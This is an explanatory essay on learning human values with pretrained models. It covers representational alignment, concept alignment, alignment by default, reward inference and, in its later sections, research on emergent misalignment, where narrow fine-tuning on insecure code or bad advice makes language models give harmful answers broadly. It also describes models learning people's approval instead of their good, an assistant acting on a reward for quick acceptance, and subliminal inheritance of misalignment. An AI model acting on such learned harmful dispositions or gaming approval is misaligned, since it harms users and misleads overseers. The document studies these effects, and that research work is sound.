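In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a robot assistant that steals some candy and gets a mild penalty from its owner. It should then avoid worse kinds of theft without having to try them, but whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar. To compare a model's sense of similarity with people's, they collect similarity ratings for each pair of actions from both and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets, which they call the model's *representational alignment*. It is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

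Their theory concerns a learner that predicts the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions that someone has already rated. Suppose there are two rated actions, with ratings y₁ and y₂ measured from a neutral point of 0. If the new action is equally similar to both, the learner predicts

c (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d),

where c is the similarity of the new action to each old one and d is the similarity of the old ones to each other. Dividing by 1 + d keeps the learner from counting the same lesson twice.

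For example, suppose a person rates stealing candy at −30 and stealing a bicycle at −40, with d = 0.4, and that c = 0.7 for stealing a phone. The prediction for the phone is 0.7 × (−70)/1.4 = −35. A learner that puts c at 0.4 predicts −20, which is off by 15. An error of 0.3 in d instead gives about −29 or −45, which is off by only about 6 or 10. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a learner most needs to recognize how new actions resemble old ones. They extend the argument to any number of examples, but only when all the similarities of each kind are equal, so it illustrates the effect without proving it in general.

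Their first experiments used 50 simulated actions with moral scores. The researchers calculated a table of similarities from those scores, corrupted it to varying degrees, and gave it to three learning methods. Over more than 2,300 runs, the rank correlation between representational alignment and average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the method. Much of this correlation was built in, because an uncorrupted table already contained most of what the methods had to learn. A more useful finding is that below a certain level of alignment, the methods did worse than a standard one that uses no table and learns about each action separately.

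### Fifty actions and ten kinds of value

The main experiment used people's real judgements of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, which Wynn and colleagues took from a collection of moral situations. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings of 20 people. They also collected people's judgements of how similar the actions were. For comparison, they obtained similarities from 16 models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and asked four versions of GPT directly for similarity ratings.

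A simple learner then took each model's similarities as input. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one action from a small selection and received that action's average human rating plus random noise. Only 25 of the actions appeared in this phase. The learner then had to choose among the other 25 without updating its estimates. The researchers ran this 100 times for each model.

The table shows the rank correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and how well the learner did. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad, so negative numbers in the middle column mean that more human-like models took fewer bad actions.

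| Value | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
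| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities helped with new actions for nine of the ten values. As the theory predicts, the correlation for morality rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only between old and new actions. They found no significant benefit for difficulty, and suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends on who does it.

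The evidence that human-like models learn more safely is weaker than the paper suggests. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the more human-like models took slightly more bad actions while learning, even though their average ratings were higher.

Two further tests are more convincing because the researchers changed the similarities directly instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. In one, gradually blending each model's similarities with people's improved the results for every model. In the other, the researchers replaced human similarities with ones based only on the length of each description. When learning morality, the learner took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 rounds with human similarities and 594 with length-based ones. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities did better, with 31 bad choices against 72 for human similarities.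 Human similarities therefore suit the prediction of human judgements but are not better for every task.

When nine chat models from 2024 played a text version of the game, most averaged less than one immoral action. Representational alignment had a correlation of only 0.1 with average reward, since the models' training had already covered most of what they could learn from the game. Models like these would need a harder test, perhaps on the values of one unusual person instead of the ratings used here, which were averaged over English-speaking internet users in the United States.

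The learner's task in these experiments was also easier than learning from people's actions, because it received ratings that were defined as the values and so couldn't be mistaken. Human-like similarities reduce the number of ratings a system needs, but they don't show whether the person who eats cake on 70% of evenings would be better off with salad.

### When people divide the world differently

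A learner with good concepts can still misread someone who isn't using them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Formally, they replace the true transition probabilities T with the person's simplified picture of them, T̃, which they call a *construal*. The learner infers the construal and the reward together:

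P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In a second example, Alice would rather get coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she may not realise it is unlocked. Suppose we see her make three trips. On the first trip, the bakery has an open entrance, and she goes there. On the other two, she would have to go through the unlocked building to reach the bakery, and she goes to the restaurant.

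Assume that Alice picks her favourite 90% of the time when both places seem reachable, and otherwise goes to the one that does. If she knows about the building, the probability of these trips is

- 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery
- 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant

A learner that assumes she knows about the building therefore concludes, by 9 to 1, that she prefers the restaurant. If she doesn't know about it, only the first trip involves a choice, and the probability of her trips is 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers the restaurant. A learner that initially considers both construals equally likely adds the probabilities from the two cases, getting 0.909 for the bakery and 0.181 for the restaurant, and concludes by 5 to 1 that she prefers the bakery. It can do so because the entrance was open on one trip. If the bakery had been behind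 the building every time, the learner could hardly have told ignorance from dislike.

The result was similar in simulated mazes, where some demonstrators overlooked the gaps in certain walls. When the demonstrator's favourite goal lay behind a gap, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. Rane and colleagues also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Their answers correlated with the joint method's at 0.970 and with the standard method's at 0.757, though each figure is based on only four scenarios.

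They also bound how much the mistake can cost. The policy learned from the person's construal and the policy learned from the true environment differ in value by at most

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃),

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms and the difference sums the changes in probability over all next states. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor in front is 90. Someone who takes an open door for a solid wall is wrong by 2, the largest difference there can be, so the bound is 180. No two policies in such an environment can differ by more than 20, so the bound promises nothing here. It becomes reassuring only when the person's picture of the world is nearly right.

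Alice's case resembles the errors about people's options described earlier, but here the learner can also work out what the person overlooked. To do so, it needs a list of things people might overlook. The researchers gave it a list of one, and acknowledge that real settings would have countless more. A pretrained model might supply such a list, because people write so much about what others fail to notice or understand. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values.

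### Alignment by default

A more ambitious argument, known as *alignment by default*, is that ordinary pretraining may already give a network a concept of human values, or something close to one. To predict text or pictures well, a network has to find compact descriptions of the things in the world. People's values concern many of the same things, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than quantum fields or arbitrary collections of atoms. If the network has learned such a concept, a modest number of labelled examples would be enough to identify it. The argument doesn't require people to have a utility function, only that their values take few extra bits to describe once a system knows about the rest of the world.

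In terms of learning theory, the benefit is needing fewer labelled examples. If a person's values take a million bits to describe in terms of raw data, the PAC formula with ε = δ = 0.01 gives a requirement of about 69 million labelled examples. If the network has a single concept of human values, and 30 bits are enough to pick it out, about 2,500 examples are enough. This approach is compatible with inverse reinforcement learning, since one network could learn from unlabelled text and demonstrations at the same time.

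One objection is that the network may not have the concept. There is a strong argument that it has concepts for the things people care about, such as trees, because those concepts help predict the world. The argument is weaker for values themselves. A network may contain dozens of overlapping notions of fairness, each useful for predicting a different group of people, but no single notion that we could call fairness. Pretraining then reduces the number of examples needed by less, because the examples have to pick out a combination of notions.

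The network may also contain a neighbouring concept that fits the labels better. Suppose people label answers as good or bad, and 2% of their labels are mistakes, perhaps because a persuasive answer took them in. "What people approve of" predicts every label, whereas "what is good for people" gets one in 50 wrong. Each example then costs the second hypothesis an average of

0.02 log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits.

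Even if the learner began with odds of a million to one (20 bits) in favour of what is good for people over what they approve of, the two would be equally likely after about 140 examples. More labels from the same people would only make approval more likely. A better pretrained model wouldn't help either, because an accurate representation of people will include an accurate concept of their approval.

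Builders could try to avoid this by using few examples, so that the prior determines which concept the network learns, or by labelling the examples more carefully. Using few examples works only if the network's biases favour the intended concept, and careful labelling requires someone to recognise the mistakes. Both require builders to make the normative assumptions that the pretrained model was supposed to supply.

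### Inferring the reward of a trained language model

Engineers know the reward they used to train a language model, so they can treat the model as the demonstrator and check a learner's inferences against that reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, trained several language models to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They collected answers from each model before and after this training and assumed that the later answer in each pair had the higher reward.

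Their learner uses the reward

R(o) = θ·h(o),

where h(o) is the representation of answer o in a pretrained model, which stays fixed, and θ contains the weights to be learned. This is the weighted sum of features from Abbeel and Ng's work, except that nobody has to write the features down. As usual, many different weights fit the same pairs.

Patel and colleagues narrow down the possible reward weights θ by concentrating on pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. If d is the difference between the representations of the two answers, an ordinary pair requires θ·d ≥ 0, and each of these hard pairs requires θ·d ≥ M for some positive margin M. They prove that fewer weights satisfy the stricter conditions.

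By itself, this theorem excludes very little, because any θ that ranks a hard pair correctly satisfies the stricter condition once we multiply θ by a large enough number. As with Ng and Russell's margin, the condition matters only if something limits the size of the reward. The method does this by penalising large weights in the part of the reward that handles hard pairs, so in practice it favours rewards that separate those pairs clearly.

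In the experiments, the inferred rewards were closer to the true reward than those from standard methods. When the researchers retrained the original models with the inferred rewards, toxicity fell almost as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that pretrained representations contain the right features for toxicity, which people often discuss, but not that they contain the right features for values people seldom put into words.

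The method also assumes that the trained model's answer is always better. If training made a particular answer worse, the pair will probably look like a hard case, and requiring a larger margin will push the learner further toward the worse answer. To limit the effect of such errors, the method gives hard pairs less weight as training goes on.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. Auditors can see how the distribution narrows with more evidence and where it stays wide. They then train a model with the inferred reward to check whether it behaves as expected. This test catches rewards that describe the model's answers but would not produce them. It cannot distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior later.

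### Narrow training with broad effects

The toxicity experiments tested whether a learner could recover what engineers had taught a model. A model can also learn far more than its examples contain. Betley and co-authors found by accident that training a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it.

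The insecure code fits at least two hypotheses about what the trainers wanted: that the model should write insecure code, or that it should harm people in general. As with the agent that ran past the coin, the examples don't distinguish the two. Much of the bias toward one or the other comes from pretraining. Someone who read thousands of examples of a doctor giving dangerous advice would likewise form an opinion of the doctor's character, and wouldn't expect good financial advice from them.

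*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* made the effect easier to study. Only 67% of the earlier models' answers were coherent, compared with 99% for models trained on the new datasets. The effect also appeared in models with 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had used models with 32 billion.

A change of remarkably small size was enough to cause it. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W. The researchers left W alone and trained only an addition to it made from two vectors, u and v:

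Wx + u (v·x).

The vector v determines how strongly the addition responds to an input, and u determines the direction in which it pushes the result. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The change probably makes the model use knowledge it already had, since such a small change could hardly contain a new theory of how to harm people across many subjects.

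A narrow solution also exists, in which the model gives bad advice on one subject and behaves well elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite Soligo and co-authors' earlier finding that training reaches the broad solution more easily and that the broad solution is more stable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps, looking for a run that learned the financial examples at least as well as another but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. The differences between schedules shrank as they tested the models on more answers, so none of the schedules really achieved this. In most of their tests, models that had learned the narrow examples better gave harmful answers more often.

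### How far the change spreads

Emergent misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others, and this variation gives a clue to the bias behind it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted where it would appear by examining models before the harmful training. They averaged the representations of the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. After training on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

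Wynn and colleagues relied on the same mechanism. A model applies what it learns from examples to whatever it represents as similar, whether it learns a person's moral ratings or a habit of giving dangerous advice. Zhang and colleagues found further signs of this. Training shifted the model's representations of test and training questions in much the same direction, and the shifts were more alike when the two kinds of question overlapped more.

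Single answers are harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the network layer with the best correlation, though the pattern held in many layers. For individual questions, Zhang and colleagues explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness using representations from before the training. Another language model judged the answers in both studies. When Li and colleagues checked 200 answers, its scores correlated with a human's at about 0.6.

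Models also seem to judge similarity differently from people in at least one respect. Li and colleagues rewrote the same material in different formats, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that contained the same false rule. Using code instead of advice-column questions and answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. A person would probably consider the false rule just as dangerous in either form. This result is discouraging for learning values, because how far the models generalized from the examples depended partly on their format.

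*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar weakness in attempts to undo the damage. A difference in response length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Some researchers explain the broad change as a switch to an evil character, or *persona*, that the model learned from human writing. This would fit the story about the doctor. If so, different harmful datasets should push a model's internal state in the same direction. Li and colleagues compared these directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.77 between medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code.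 Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers *more* harmful.

They also told models to act as an evil character, without any training, and found no link between how harmful an answer was and how far the prompt was from the training data. This is strong evidence against a complete and uniform switch of character, but it doesn't exclude a partial one, in which the model takes on a harmful role mainly in conversations that resemble its training.

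Some of the change may also come from the loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from real answers to chemistry questions on a public website, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the upvoted ones caused some too, even though good chemistry answers give no reason to infer that their writers were malicious. The trained models' harmlessness scores on general questions also correlated weakly, at about 0.30 on average, with those of the original pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to be helpful. Further training may therefore bring back some of the pretrained model's behaviour whatever the new examples contain. The difference between the effects of the two datasets is a better measure of what a model learned from bad examples than the total effect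 of either.

### Predicting human judgements and acting on them

A pretrained model can contain a great deal of knowledge about what people value without acting on it. Li and colleagues chose their test prompts by giving 2,000 candidates to a small language model instructed to be evil. The model gave clearly harmful answers to 822 of them. Without the instruction, the same model with the same weights is an ordinary helpful assistant, so its behavior depended on which part of its knowledge the instruction elicited.

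Pretraining leaves this open because human writing comes from kind people and cruel ones, and from novelists who can imagine both. A model that predicts all of it must represent what people approve of and what horrifies them. An accurate concept of harm is equally useful for avoiding harm and for causing it. Wynn and colleagues show that human-like representations make it easier to learn people's ratings. Their result also implies that these representations would make it easier to learn the opposite ratings, since reversing the sign of every rating doesn't change the similarities between actions.

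Later training therefore has to determine which values the model acts on, and reading the training data may not reveal what the model learned from it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) studies emergent misalignment and *subliminal learning*, in which one model inherits another's misalignment through training data that seem benign.

A builder can still use a pretrained model to propose features, such as health or fairness, that engineers couldn't define in code, to suggest what a person might have overlooked, or to estimate how likely people are to call a choice a lapse. These are all predictions about people, so the builder can compare them with what people say. The builder needs to test separately whether the finished system acts on the right values, preferably with prompts both near to and far from its training examples, and in more than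 one format. For example, an assistant might correctly predict that most people would call another slice of cake a lapse, but order the cake anyway because its later training rewarded it for dinners that users accepted immediately.
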